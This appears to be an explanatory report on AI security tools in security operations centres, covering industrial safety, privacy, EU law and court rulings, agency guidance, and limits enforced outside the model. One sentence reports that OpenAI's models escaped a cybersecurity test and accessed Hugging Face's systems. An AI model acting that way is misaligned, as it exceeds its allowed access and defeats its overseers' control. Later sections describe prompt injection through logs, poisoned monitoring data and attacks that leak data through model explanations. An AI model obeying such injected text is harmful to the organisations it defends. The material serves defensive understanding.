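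In November 2026, the US National Security Agency's classified internal network suffered three days of disruption. The director of national intelligence said that some systems had not come back up after staff patched them (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). The patches fixed flaws in the programming language PHP. The outage came during a wider rush to patch flaws that AI had found, but *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reported that it was unknown whether AI had found the PHP flaws. Either way, hurried maintenance caused the disruption, not a tool's decision.

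### Industrial systems

Operational technology (OT) is the equipment that controls physical processes, such as the pumps in a water plant or the signals at a junction. A mistaken response in OT can injure people directly, and there may be much less time to reverse it.

Suppose a security tool detects strange commands going to the controller of a cooling pump and isolates the controller, which stops the pump. If the liquid warms by 2°C a minute and becomes dangerous after a rise of 30°C, the operators have 15 minutes to notice, decide what to do and restart the pump, whereas the payroll administrator had nearly three hours. If the vessel bursts, restarting the pump will not repair it. But leaving the controller connected could be just as dangerous if an attacker is sending the commands.

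The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other government bodies, from seven countries in all, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The document covers AI in operational technology generally, including maintenance and quality control, so only parts of it concern security tools. It offers expert advice and does not measure how often AI causes accidents.

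It warns most firmly that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, partly because they can produce plausible but false information. It also warns that false alarms can cause unnecessary downtime or safety incidents and distract operators into making further errors. CISA therefore advises operators to compare the number of false and true alarms.

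The guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. It notes that this may not be enough, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Operators should therefore also define the limits of safe behaviour and have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. The safe state varies by industry, and switching everything off may be the wrong choice, as it was for the cooling pump. Manual control also works only if staff can still do it, and the guidance warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose those skills.

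The guidance also favors designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system without giving it standing access back in. A security tool outside the plant could then analyze the pump's records and warn the operators, but it could not stop the pump. The tool therefore could not cause that accident, but someone in the plant would have to stop the attack.

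## Privacy limits on what a tool collects, sends and keeps

A security tool can violate people's privacy even if it has read-only access and can't stop a pump or lock out a clerk, because reading people's data may itself harm them.

Defence and privacy conflict because the records that help detect attacks also reveal people's private lives. If a clerk's account signs in from a new country at 02:14, that may be the first evidence of a stolen password. But if the clerk is travelling, the record shows which country they were in, how late they were awake and what they were reading. The tool also needs a baseline of normal activity for every account, so it has to monitor everyone. In the earlier example, 99.99% of the 1,000,000 daily events were legitimate.

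Clearing an innocent person can require more personal data than flagging them. The sign-in and file logs were enough to raise the payroll alert, but an analyst may need the clerk's travel bookings and calendar to close it. A strict limit on what the tool may read would protect the clerk's privacy but make a mistaken lockout more likely.

### Personal data in the payroll case

Personal data is information about a person the holder can identify, directly or by combining it with other information. Each step of the payroll case could violate someone's privacy.

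| Step | Personal data | Possible violation |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Time and place of each sign-in, device, files opened | Recording everyone's full browsing history when sign-ins and file counts would do |
| Analysis | A baseline of the clerk's usual hours and locations | Giving the baseline to a manager who wants to check working hours |
| Transfer to an outside model provider | Names, addresses and log extracts in the prompt | Including the contents of the salary files |
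| Explanation | The clerk's activity compared with that of colleagues | Telling the clerk where a colleague was that night |
| Storage | The alert, the agent's transcript and any screenshots | Keeping all of it for years after an analyst closes the alert as benign |

The salary files and the transcript affect more people than the account holder. The files describe everyone on the payroll, and the transcript records how the analyst worked.

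### Excessive monitoring without a leak

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information. Privacy also covers whether an organisation should collect the information and what the organisation may do with it. A company that stored ten years of its employees' browsing history on a secure server would keep the data confidential but still monitor its staff too much.

In the university SOC described earlier, Banstola and colleagues ran the agent locally, so no internal addresses, hostnames or identities left the network. But the agent's software kept every query and raw result, including the lookups that linked network addresses to people. Its logs also showed how individual analysts worked, and the researchers prevented one misuse of them by denying SOC managers access.

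Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 aprile 2025* (2025), a decision by Italy's data protection authority, shows how a regulator may treat monitoring when nobody has alleged a leak. It concerned ordinary security logs kept by Lombardy's regional government. AI was not central to the case, but an AI tool would build its baselines from logs like these.

Lombardy recorded the websites its employees visited, including failed attempts to open blocked sites, and kept the records for 365 days. It divided the identifying information among three suppliers. One held the browsing log, which listed only each machine's network address. Another could match that address to a machine, and a third could match the machine to an employee. Lombardy would combine their information only if a court asked or if a security alarm on a set list indicated that real damage was likely. It reported that no alarm in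 the previous 12 months had required this.

Lombardy argued that it needed to keep logs for a long time because some attackers stay hidden for months or years. Their attacks may consist of many small actions, such as connections at odd hours, that look suspicious only when analysed together. It also said it had never used the logs to check on an employee's behaviour.

Garante Privacy gave Lombardy credit for dividing the data and restricting access to it. But the suppliers held the data on Lombardy's behalf, so Lombardy could still have them recombine it, and the employees remained identifiable. Browsing can also reveal a person's private life, especially when they work from home. The regulator concluded that the combination of collecting everyone's browsing data in advance, keeping it for a year and being able to trace it to individuals was disproportionate to the aim of network security.

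Italian law also requires an agreement with unions, or official authorisation, for systems that could monitor workers remotely. Lombardy had neither until it signed agreements during the investigation, and it had not assessed the privacy risks before it started.

The regulator ordered Lombardy to:

- keep identifiable browsing logs for no more than 90 days, and anonymise anything it keeps longer;
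- anonymise the records of failed attempts to open blocked sites;
- investigate alarms at the level of a department first, and examine a single workstation only if that fails;
- encrypt the names of the employees assigned to each machine.

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined Lombardy €25,000 over the browsing logs and €20,000 over email metadata (such as senders, recipients and subject lines) that it had kept for 90 days. The law firm DLA Piper, in *The Garante issues first GDPR fine over employees email metadata privacy breach* (2025), puts the total at €50,000, including €5,000 over old technical-support requests. It adds that a private company could have faced a considerably higher fine.

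The decision does not refute Lombardy's argument about slow attacks. If an intruder broke in 120 days ago, a 90-day limit has already removed the first 30 days of identifiable browsing records. The anonymised logs might show that some machine contacted the attacker's server during that time, but not which one. Lombardy had gone a year without needing to identify anyone, which weakens its case for keeping identifiable records for a year. But serious intrusions are rare, so one year without that need is little evidence.

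The university's agent routinely traced addresses to devices and then to their owners, which Lombardy reserved for exceptional cases. An Italian employer that wanted a similar agent would probably have to justify doing so for ordinary alerts. In March 2026, the same regulator decided a case involving ITAS Mutua, which, like Lombardy, had retained data for a long time. The company had kept browsing logs for 12 months and email backups for five years after employees left, and had told staff about neither, according to the law firm Portolano Cavallo's *Corporate email and employee rights*.

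### Ways to limit the data, and what they cost

The most dependable way to protect privacy is to collect less data, since nobody can leak or misuse a record that doesn't exist. The file server could log that the clerk opened 900 files in the salary folder without logging their contents. The drawback is that an investigator may later want a detail that nobody recorded.

An organisation can also use pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes and restricts who may reverse them. If the clerk is "U-17" in every log, the tool can still detect that U-17 signed in from a new country and opened 900 files, and the identity system could disable the account without showing anyone the name. But an analyst who wants to phone the clerk at 02:16 needs someone with access to the key, who may be unavailable at that hour. The codes also don't always hide identities, because colleagues will know who U-17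 is if only one payroll clerk is abroad that week.

Redaction removes sensitive details before a model sees the text. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) treats the model's provider as only "semi-trusted", so the provider receives a redacted extract of the log. A second filter blocks the model's reply if it contains details such as names, email addresses, internal network addresses or hardware addresses.

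Investigations depend on details like these. The university's agent used internal addresses and hardware addresses to find a device's owner. On 12 of 108 tickets, analysts had to add missing details about the device, user or traffic by hand. A filter that blocked those details would have blocked many useful reports. Software inside the SOC can sometimes supply a substitute for them.

| Detail removed | What the investigation loses | Possible substitute |
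|---|---|---|
| Employee's name | The link between the sign-in, the files and the travel booking | The same code in every record |
| Outside network address | A check of the address's reputation | Local software runs the check and passes on the result |
| Location | Whether one person could have travelled between two sign-ins | Local software calculates this and passes on "possible" or "impossible" |
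| File names | Whether the files match a normal pay run | The number of files of each type |
| Text of an email | Wording that suggests a scam | None that is reliable |

Each substitute requires an engineer to decide beforehand what will matter. This reduces an agent's main advantage, its ability to follow a lead nobody anticipated. If the thief used an account called "payro11" to imitate "payroll", a model given only codes would miss the resemblance.

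The filters also slow each call. In Koutidis and colleagues' tests on a single computer, the median call took 0.31 seconds without the filters and 14.14 seconds with them. At one call per alert, processing the earlier example's 1,100 daily alerts one at a time would take over four hours instead of about six minutes. The tests measured how well the filters caught malicious instructions hidden in logs, not how much personal data they would catch.

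If the SOC runs the model locally, it doesn't have to send data to a provider or remove details the investigation needs. But it has to buy and maintain the hardware, and usually has to use a smaller model than the best commercial ones. The university mostly used one with 30 billion parameters, and Koutidis and colleagues used one with 14 billion. Running the model locally also does not prevent excessive collection, misuse by managers or keeping records too long.

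### Deleting data from a record that must last

An auditor needs a lasting record of the payroll lockout, but privacy law may require the company to delete the clerk's data. The tamper-evident logs described earlier make deletion harder, because removing an entry breaks the chain of hashes.

One solution is crypto-erasure, which makes data unreadable by destroying the key that decrypts it. The company could encrypt the details of each incident with a separate key and calculate the chain from hashes of those details. To delete an incident, it would destroy that incident's key. Every encrypted copy would become unreadable, including those in backups, while the chain remained intact. This works only if nobody has kept a copy of the key or of the unencrypted text.

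Kodathala uses the same term for a somewhat different method in aiAuthZ, the gateway that checks and logs an agent's commands. A single master key encrypts the sensitive fields, including messages and the details of each command. Destroying that key would erase everyone's data, so the software instead clears the encrypted fields of old entries and marks them as redacted. It keeps the entries, with each decision and a hash of the content, and adds a record of the redaction to the chain, which still passes verification. The master key can still decrypt any copies of the cleared fields in backups, so the company has to clear those too.

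The remaining entry is still personal data if someone could connect it to a person. A user ID clearly makes that possible, but the stated reason for a decision may also identify someone. For example, aiAuthZ records reasons such as "path_denied" followed by the file's location, which can include an employee's name.

A hash can identify someone too, if the original text is easy to guess. Suppose the text was "disable account" followed by the username of one of a company's 2,000 employees. Anyone with the staff list could hash all 2,000 possibilities in well under a second and find the match. Guessing a long conversation full of unpredictable details would be hopeless. In the Lombardy case, the regulator wanted identification to be extremely unlikely in practice, and a hash of the short command would fail that test.

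Engineers can prevent guessing by adding a long random value to the content before hashing it, and later deleting both. But then auditors can't confirm a guess either. If no random value were added, an auditor who suspects that the agent locked the payroll director's account could hash that command and compare the result with the log, and so could a curious colleague.

It is often simpler to finish the audit before deleting the data. If the company kept its lockout records for 90 days, the auditor would have until 30 December to check October's lockouts before the earliest records disappeared. The company could then keep the audit's result and delete most of the details. This doesn't help if a dispute begins a year later. Privacy laws often let organisations keep data they need for legal claims, but the company has to know about the claim before it deletes the data.

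### Explanations that disclose other people's data

Suppose the clerk asks why the tool locked the account. The agent answers that 900 files was far more than any colleague had opened, and that one colleague had signed in from the same hotel without causing an alert. This may be a good explanation, but it also reveals where that colleague was staying.

An explanation can also reveal whose data a detector was trained on. An attempt to find this out is called a membership inference attack. If the training data came from past break-ins, an employee's presence in it might reveal that someone had once stolen their password.

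According to *TIER* (2026), *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2021) was the first paper to show that explanations can make such attacks possible. It examines explanations that work backwards through a neural network to measure how strongly each feature affects the output. A model is often more certain about records it trained on, so small changes to those records barely affect its score. The explanation for one of them might give three features weights of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.00, which have a variance of about 0.00007. For an unfamiliar record, the weights might be 0.40, −0.30 and 0.10, with a variance of about 0.08. An attacker can guess that the record with the lower variance was in the training data.

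Researchers have since found many other attacks. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies, nine of which cover membership inference. Others cover attacks that reconstruct the private data behind an explanation. In one, the attacker submits their own records to learn how the inputs relate to the SHAP values, then uses this to estimate the inputs behind a report about someone else. Deleting "900 files" from the clerk's report might therefore not hide the number if the report still gives file volume a SHAP value of 0.375. *DeepLeak* (2026) notes that researchers demonstrated attacks of this type on leading commercial machine-learning services.

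In thirteen of the studies, attackers use explanations to copy the model. In one experiment on images of handwritten digits, building a copy that was 95% accurate took ten queries when the model returned detailed explanations and 1,000 when it returned only labels. Copying threatens the detector's secrecy more directly than anyone's privacy, but an attacker with a copy of a SOC's detector could practise evading it.

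The studies don't always show how much of the damage is due to the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues propose measuring

Δ = M(with explanation) − M(without explanation),

where M is the attack's success rate, and the attacker's knowledge and number of queries stay the same. Many studies change the attack method as well, so their results can't isolate Δ. Much of the research also uses images or standard tables of data, and its success rates may not carry over to security logs.

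These attacks may add little inside a SOC, because analysts can already read the logs. The risk is greater when explanations go to employees or customers, or when a vendor trains one detector on several companies' incidents. An attacker can sometimes build their own explanations from the detector's verdicts, so turning explanations off is not a complete defence. Adding noise may not help much either. In one of the copying experiments, simple changes to the explanations altered the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Differential privacy adds a calibrated amount of noise to limit how much any one person's record can affect the output, but *Explanations Leak* (2026) describes a three-way conflict between resisting attacks, keeping the model accurate and keeping its explanations useful.

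In the case of the colleague in the hotel, the company can give different readers different explanations. The analyst could see the full comparison with colleagues, while the clerk would learn only that the account had signed in from a new country and opened far more files than usual. The clerk could not then challenge the comparison, so someone with access to both sets of records would have to check it for the clerk.

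## What the law and official guidance require

The law partly determines whether a company may tell the clerk less than it tells the analyst, and whether the tool may lock the account before anyone approves. European Union law covers these questions in the most detail, mainly in the AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects personal data. Government cyber agencies have also published advice on AI agents, though the advice has no legal force of its own.

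### Compliance and safety

A tool can comply with every law, contract and policy and still let damage happen, or prevent damage by breaking a rule. Suppose a thief is using an employee's account to steal salary files, company policy requires an analyst to approve every lockout, and the analyst on call takes 40 minutes to answer. The tool can protect the files by locking the account immediately, but that breaks the policy, and if it waits for approval, the thief will have the files by then.

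Article 32 of the GDPR requires "appropriate" security for personal data, so a company may violate the GDPR by monitoring too little as well as by monitoring too much.

### Rules a machine can check

Some legal requirements are rules that software can test. For example, a program can check "keep logs for six months" by comparing the date of the oldest entry with today's date. Others are standards, which need judgement. No program can settle whether monitoring is "proportionate", because that depends on its purpose, how far it intrudes and whether something milder would have worked.

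Most provisions contain some of each:

| Provision | What a machine can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a high-risk AI system's logs (AI Act, Articles 19 and 26) | Whether the logs go back six months | Whether the system's purpose calls for longer, or privacy law for less |
| Reporting a breach of personal data (GDPR, Article 33) | Whether the report went out within 72 hours | When the company became "aware", and whether the breach is unlikely to put people at risk |
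| Human oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | Whether a stop control exists | Whether people can oversee the system "effectively" |

Data protection law can override the six-month rule. In the Lombardy case, the Italian regulator allowed identifiable browsing logs to be kept for only 90 days. If an agent's log contained such records, a program that checked only whether logs were kept for six months could lead the company to keep them too long.

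An organisation can replace a standard such as "proportionate" with a rule of its own. For example, it might let a tool isolate a machine without approval only if the machine has fewer than ten users. This rule is easy to enforce and audit, but it only approximates the standard, and it would let the tool isolate the computer of the only clerk who can approve the pay run. Lombardy's 365-day limit was also a clear rule, but the regulator still found the monitoring disproportionate.

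### Whether the AI Act covers security tools

The AI Act's duties on logging and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act. Most SOC tools probably fit neither description.

The closest entry in Annex III covers safety components in critical infrastructure, which includes digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. But under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components. A recital explains a law's purpose and guides its interpretation, but it is not an operative rule.

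The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples of excluded tools, including a honeypot (a decoy that attracts attackers) that neutralises threats in real time and a tool that helps detect unauthorised access. The draft also limits the infrastructure category to organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical. An ordinary company's payroll detector would therefore fall outside the category on both grounds.

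Security tools that can affect physical equipment are hard to classify under the European Union's AI Act. The Act's definition of a safety component has two parts. The first covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and the second covers any component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, clarified only the first part. The second still applies, and a new Article 6(1b) repeats the idea for AI systems. A waterworks tool that can isolate a pump's controller might meet the second part if it could wrongly stop the pump, even though its purpose is cybersecurity.

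The waterworks could reply that Recital 55 excludes its tool. The draft guidelines also exclude components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, who seem to include attackers. But the draft requires that a cybersecurity tool have no direct safety role, and its closest example does much less than the waterworks' tool. The tool in that example watches an electricity grid's network traffic, alerts staff, and operates independently of the systems that control the grid. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples for businesses, repeats the example.

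In other examples, an anomaly detector that supports decisions about shutting down a grid is high-risk, but one that flags anomalies for a human operator to check is not. It's hard to see a principle that would reliably separate them.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) came out in May, before the amendment, and are not binding. They acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In the meantime, the waterworks could avoid most of the problem by adopting the design CISA favours, in which the tool reads the plant's data but cannot act on the plant.

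The regulated-product route to high-risk status once looked like a bigger concern for security vendors. Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission* describes a Commission document that treated AI cybersecurity in wireless devices as high-risk. The July amendment added Article 6(1c), which excludes products that need an outside assessment solely because of risks other than health and safety. This probably takes many of those devices out of the high-risk category.

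### When a security tool monitors workers

Annex III also lists AI systems intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers, or to make decisions about their terms of work, promotion or dismissal. A baseline of the clerk's usual hours and locations is a record of behaviour, so this category may matter more to a SOC than the infrastructure category.

The European Commission's *Employment*, another page of examples, excludes incidental monitoring from the category. One example is a courier company's tool that tracks parcels and alerts only the employee in charge when one goes astray. None of the examples is a security tool, but a detector that reports unusual sign-ins only to the SOC seems similar.

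The tool becomes high-risk if the company also uses the scores to judge its staff, for example by sending managers a monthly ranking of who works late. The Act's exceptions for minor tasks don't apply to systems that profile people. Under Article 25, a company that gives a tool a new, high-risk purpose also takes on the legal duties of its provider, which are much heavier than a customer's.

Locking a worker out of a system could count as a decision about their work. The draft guidelines include decisions that a person formally makes while relying significantly on the tool's output, so an analyst's signature would not be enough to exclude a lockout. But they exclude day-to-day decisions that don't materially alter a worker's rights or obligations, so one night without access to the payroll server probably wouldn't count.

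Permanently closing an account is more serious. In one of the Commission's examples, a tutoring platform automatically suspends tutors with low ratings and eventually deactivates them. The Commission treats this as termination because the tutors can no longer accept lessons. A fraud detector that permanently closed a self-employed courier's account would have the same effect. The Commission defines termination by its result, although the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose and the vendor could argue that the tool's purpose is security.

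### What high-risk status would require

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article lists specific fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. It doesn't require hash chains or independently written records, so a log could satisfy Article 12 and still be too weak to prove who approved a lockout.

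Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without enough checking), override or reverse its output, and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action, so human supervision might be enough if the supervisor can step in before harm is done. An employer must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and tell workers before using such a system on them.

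The July 2026 amendment did not change Articles 12 and 14 or Annex III, but it postponed the duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If one unit of a model was sold in time, the exemption also covers later units of that model. This rule suits a detector that stays the same for years, but it's less clear how it would apply to an agent whose vendor replaces the underlying language model every few months.

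Article 4, as amended, already requires every organisation that uses AI at work, whatever the risk, to support its staff's AI literacy. The organisation need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

For most SOC tools, the GDPR matters more than the AI Act. It applies whenever a tool processes personal data, and the EU's amendment of the AI Act expressly leaves the GDPR unaffected.

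A company needs a legal basis for processing personal data, such as a legitimate interest. Recital 49 of the GDPR recognises network and information security as a legitimate interest, as far as the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate". But the company still has to show that it needs the particular data and that its employees' interests don't outweigh its own.

Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect the person in a similarly significant way. A company may make such decisions only if:

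- they are necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises them, with suitable safeguards; or
- the person has explicitly consented.

If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Recital 71 mentions laws that authorise automated decisions to prevent fraud or keep a service secure, but the company needs such a law and can't rely on its own security policy.

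A month's suspension of someone who earns a living through the account is probably significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but a single night's lockout probably is not. Cases in between are uncertain, and whether the same command has a significant enough effect can depend on who owns the account.

The rules on automated decisions can still apply when a company buys the score from another company. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a security vendor might be making the decision if its customers routinely close every account that it scores above 0.90.

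People subject to these decisions also have a right, under Article 15, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check found the customer's credit inadequate.

The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation, in a form they could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither sending an algorithm nor describing every step in detail would be enough, but it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

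This is a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the clerk that the usual number of files would not have caused an alert. The words "actually applied" also seem to require that the explanation be faithful to how the decision was made. If an agent locked the account partly because of a severity label, a persuasive rationale that left out the label would probably fall short. A list of SHAP values might also fall short, because few clerks could understand it.

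Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a company that claims this must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law can't automatically put trade secrets first.

### Drivers locked out for suspected fraud

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already faced a harder version of this problem in April 2023. Uber's software had flagged signs of fraud by drivers in Britain and Portugal, a specialist team had dealt with the alerts, and Uber had closed the drivers' accounts. This process was much like a SOC's. Uber also had a security reason for saying little about how it had detected the suspected fraud.

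The drivers argued that these were solely automated decisions under Article 22. Uber replied that its risk team had reviewed the cases. The district court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court held that Uber had failed to show that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. In particular, Uber had not established the reviewers' qualifications or how much they knew. Because the drivers had lost access to work, the effect was significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

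Under the ruling, a company must prove that a human reviewed the decision. A timestamped record that an analyst clicked "approve" would show that a person was present, but a court might also want to know what the analyst saw, whether they were competent to judge it, and whether they could have refused. European data protection authorities, in their guidelines on automated decisions, similarly call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome.

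Uber also argued that explaining the closures would expose trade secrets and help drivers evade its fraud checks. This argument is serious because an attacker who learns that a rule allows 200 files can open 199, and honest drivers and passengers pay for fraud that Uber fails to catch. But if secrecy always took priority, a company could end a driver's livelihood over alleged fraud without saying what the driver was accused of doing, and the driver could not point out a mistake.

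The court ruled that refusing an explanation was disproportionate, given how the closures had affected the drivers, and ordered Uber to provide one. In October 2023, the district court found that Uber had still not adequately explained its decisions to two of the drivers, and held it liable for €584,000 in penalties.

Uber maintained that people had made the decisions and that the findings concerned only a few drivers and specific circumstances. The judgment depends on what Uber could prove about its own procedures, so a company with better records of its reviews might win. It also doesn't bind courts in other countries.

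A company can often reduce the conflict by disclosing the facts of the case and withholding the detection threshold. Uber could tell a driver which trips looked suspicious and why, so that an honest driver could produce a receipt or explain a detour. The payroll company could tell the clerk about the new country and the 900 files without revealing that the limit was 200. A fraudster with many accounts could still collect enough explanations to estimate the threshold. If a dispute remains, a regulator or judge can now examine the method in private under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling.

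### What the cyber agencies advise

In May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, including the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. This joint guidance covers all kinds of AI agents, so a security operations centre (SOC) has to work out how it applies to cyber defence.

The guidance has a section on accountability risks, the ways an agent can make it hard to trace what caused an action. An agent may start extra tasks or hand work to other agents without its operators noticing, and the same prompt may lead to different actions. Tools may act in parts of the system that no one monitors. Logging everything doesn't necessarily help, because the logs can be so long and repetitive that reviewers can't find what matters. In the guidance's example, several agents share the work of approving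 payments or updating records, and when something goes wrong, no one can tell which agent or design choice was responsible.

The guidance's main recommendation on approval is that the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, decide when the agent needs a person's consent. Operators should classify actions by likely impact and reversibility, and require approval for those where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. Any request to delete logs should wait for a person's approval. Several agents can approve actions with moderate stakes, but high-stakes actions should also have a person's approval.

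The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". This makes more sense as advice on where to start than as a permanent limit, because the same document recommends increasing an agent's autonomy in stages and explains how to control high-impact actions. Taken literally, the advice would rule out letting an agent isolate the payroll server, and perhaps even letting it read the payroll logs.

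Another recommendation, that an agent stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain, fits defence badly. Stopping is usually safe for an agent that pays invoices, but if a security agent stops while a thief is copying salary files, the theft continues.

Two months later, on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a note that was more encouraging to defenders. It came after OpenAI's models escaped the cybersecurity test mentioned earlier and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agency thinks agents could become a "powerful force multiplier for cyber defenders". It tells organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and extend an agent's autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards improve. It still requires human approval for high-impact actions, and adds that people should be able to review an agent's actions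 and, where necessary, reverse them. Neither document sets a time limit for approval or covers what to do if nobody responds to a request overnight.

In December 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. The profile covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. For each of these areas, it suggests a priority from 1 to 3 for the outcomes in NIST's general cybersecurity framework, such as containing an incident. The priorities help an organisation decide what to work on first, but the profile is less direct about when a person must approve an action. NIST's examples for the general framework include both security software that contains an incident automatically and responders who choose the containment action themselves.

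### Which texts bind

| Text | Legal force |
|---|---|
| GDPR | Binding now, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| AI Act's high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (whichever is higher for large companies, and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps) |
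| Court of Justice rulings | Binding on how courts throughout the EU interpret EU law |
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal's Uber judgment | Binding on the parties, and at most persuasive in other countries |
| Commission's draft guidelines | Not binding |
| Six agencies' guidance, Australian note and NIST profile | Advice only |

Official advice can gain legal force indirectly. A customer's contract may require a supplier to follow NIST's framework. The GDPR requires companies to take account of the "state of the art" when choosing security measures, so after a breach, a regulator might ask why a company ignored well-known advice.

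Following the official guidance doesn't guarantee compliance with the law, and sometimes the two conflict. The six agencies recommend monitoring an agent's prompts, tool calls, memory and internal reasoning, and keeping comprehensive logs. In a SOC, those logs would contain a lot of employees' personal data, and the GDPR requires the company to collect only the personal data it needs and delete it when it no longer needs it. The guidance carries a disclaimer that it is not legal advice, so a company that kept everything could not use the guidance as a defence.

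## Limits enforced outside the model

If an organisation followed the six agencies' advice on human approval by writing "Never disable an account without the analyst's approval" in the agent's prompt, only the agent would be enforcing that limit on itself.

### Instructions, filters and constraints

The sentence in the prompt is an instruction. The model will usually follow it, but nothing stops the command if it doesn't. A filter is a program, often a second language model, that reads the text going into or out of the agent and blocks whatever looks hostile or confidential. It makes a judgement, so it will sometimes be wrong. A constraint is a limit in separate software that stands between the agent and the systems it acts on, and that the model can't change. If the constraint requires an approval and there is none, the identity system never receives the command, whatever the model has read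 or concluded. (Developers can also train a model to respect limits, but that still leaves the decision to the model.)

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) compares telling an agent in its prompt not to leak data with having separate software check its actions. The agent had to summarise an outside document that contained hostile instructions and email the summary. With only the prompt to restrict it, the agent leaked top-secret files in all five trials. When the software checked its actions, it leaked nothing in five trials under each of three configurations, and it still completed a harmless version of the task every time. The agent ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, so the trials don't show how often current models would fail.

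Kodathala tested 15 newer models on attack scenarios adapted from real incidents. The 14 models that completed all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of them, and the most expensive model refused only half. A gateway that reserved the dangerous tools for the system's owner blocked every remaining attempt. Kodathala points out that this result was inevitable, because a gateway that denies a tool denies it to every model. The gateway is still useful to a SOC because its limit stays the same when the vendor changes the model.

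Instructions also fail when nobody is attacking. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a customer-service agent an airline's written policy. Of the calls the agent made to change bookings and other records, 66.3% broke the policy under a strict reading of the rule about asking for confirmation, and 36.8% did under a more lenient reading. With a constraint in place, the figure under the strict reading fell to 2.6%.

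Many organisations seem to rely on instructions alone. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of the rule files that agents load at the start of a task, in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control in software. They also cite an audit of three agent frameworks, all of which controlled which tools an agent could use but did not check by default what the agent asked a tool to do. Without that check, an agent with permission to disable accounts could disable anyone's account.

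### Attackers' text in the logs

Security agents need constraints more than most agents do, because attackers write some of the text these agents read. A sign-in log contains whatever username someone typed, and a web log contains whatever name the visitor's software sent. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that designers should therefore treat logs as an untrusted channel. It adds that decoy systems increase the exposure, because an attacker can write to them and expect a defender to read the result.

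Text that tries to take control of a model in this way is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why it is hard to prevent. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed by keeping commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the text it has received. David C therefore thinks the problem may never have a complete fix, and advises organisations to limit what the system can do, using safeguards that don't rely on a language model.

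An attacker can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which crafted requests planted misleading entries in monitoring data. Agents managing computer systems acted on those entries and compromised the systems. Cleaning the data before the agents read it blocked these attacks. A filter that looks only for hostile instructions could miss them, because a false entry may contain none.

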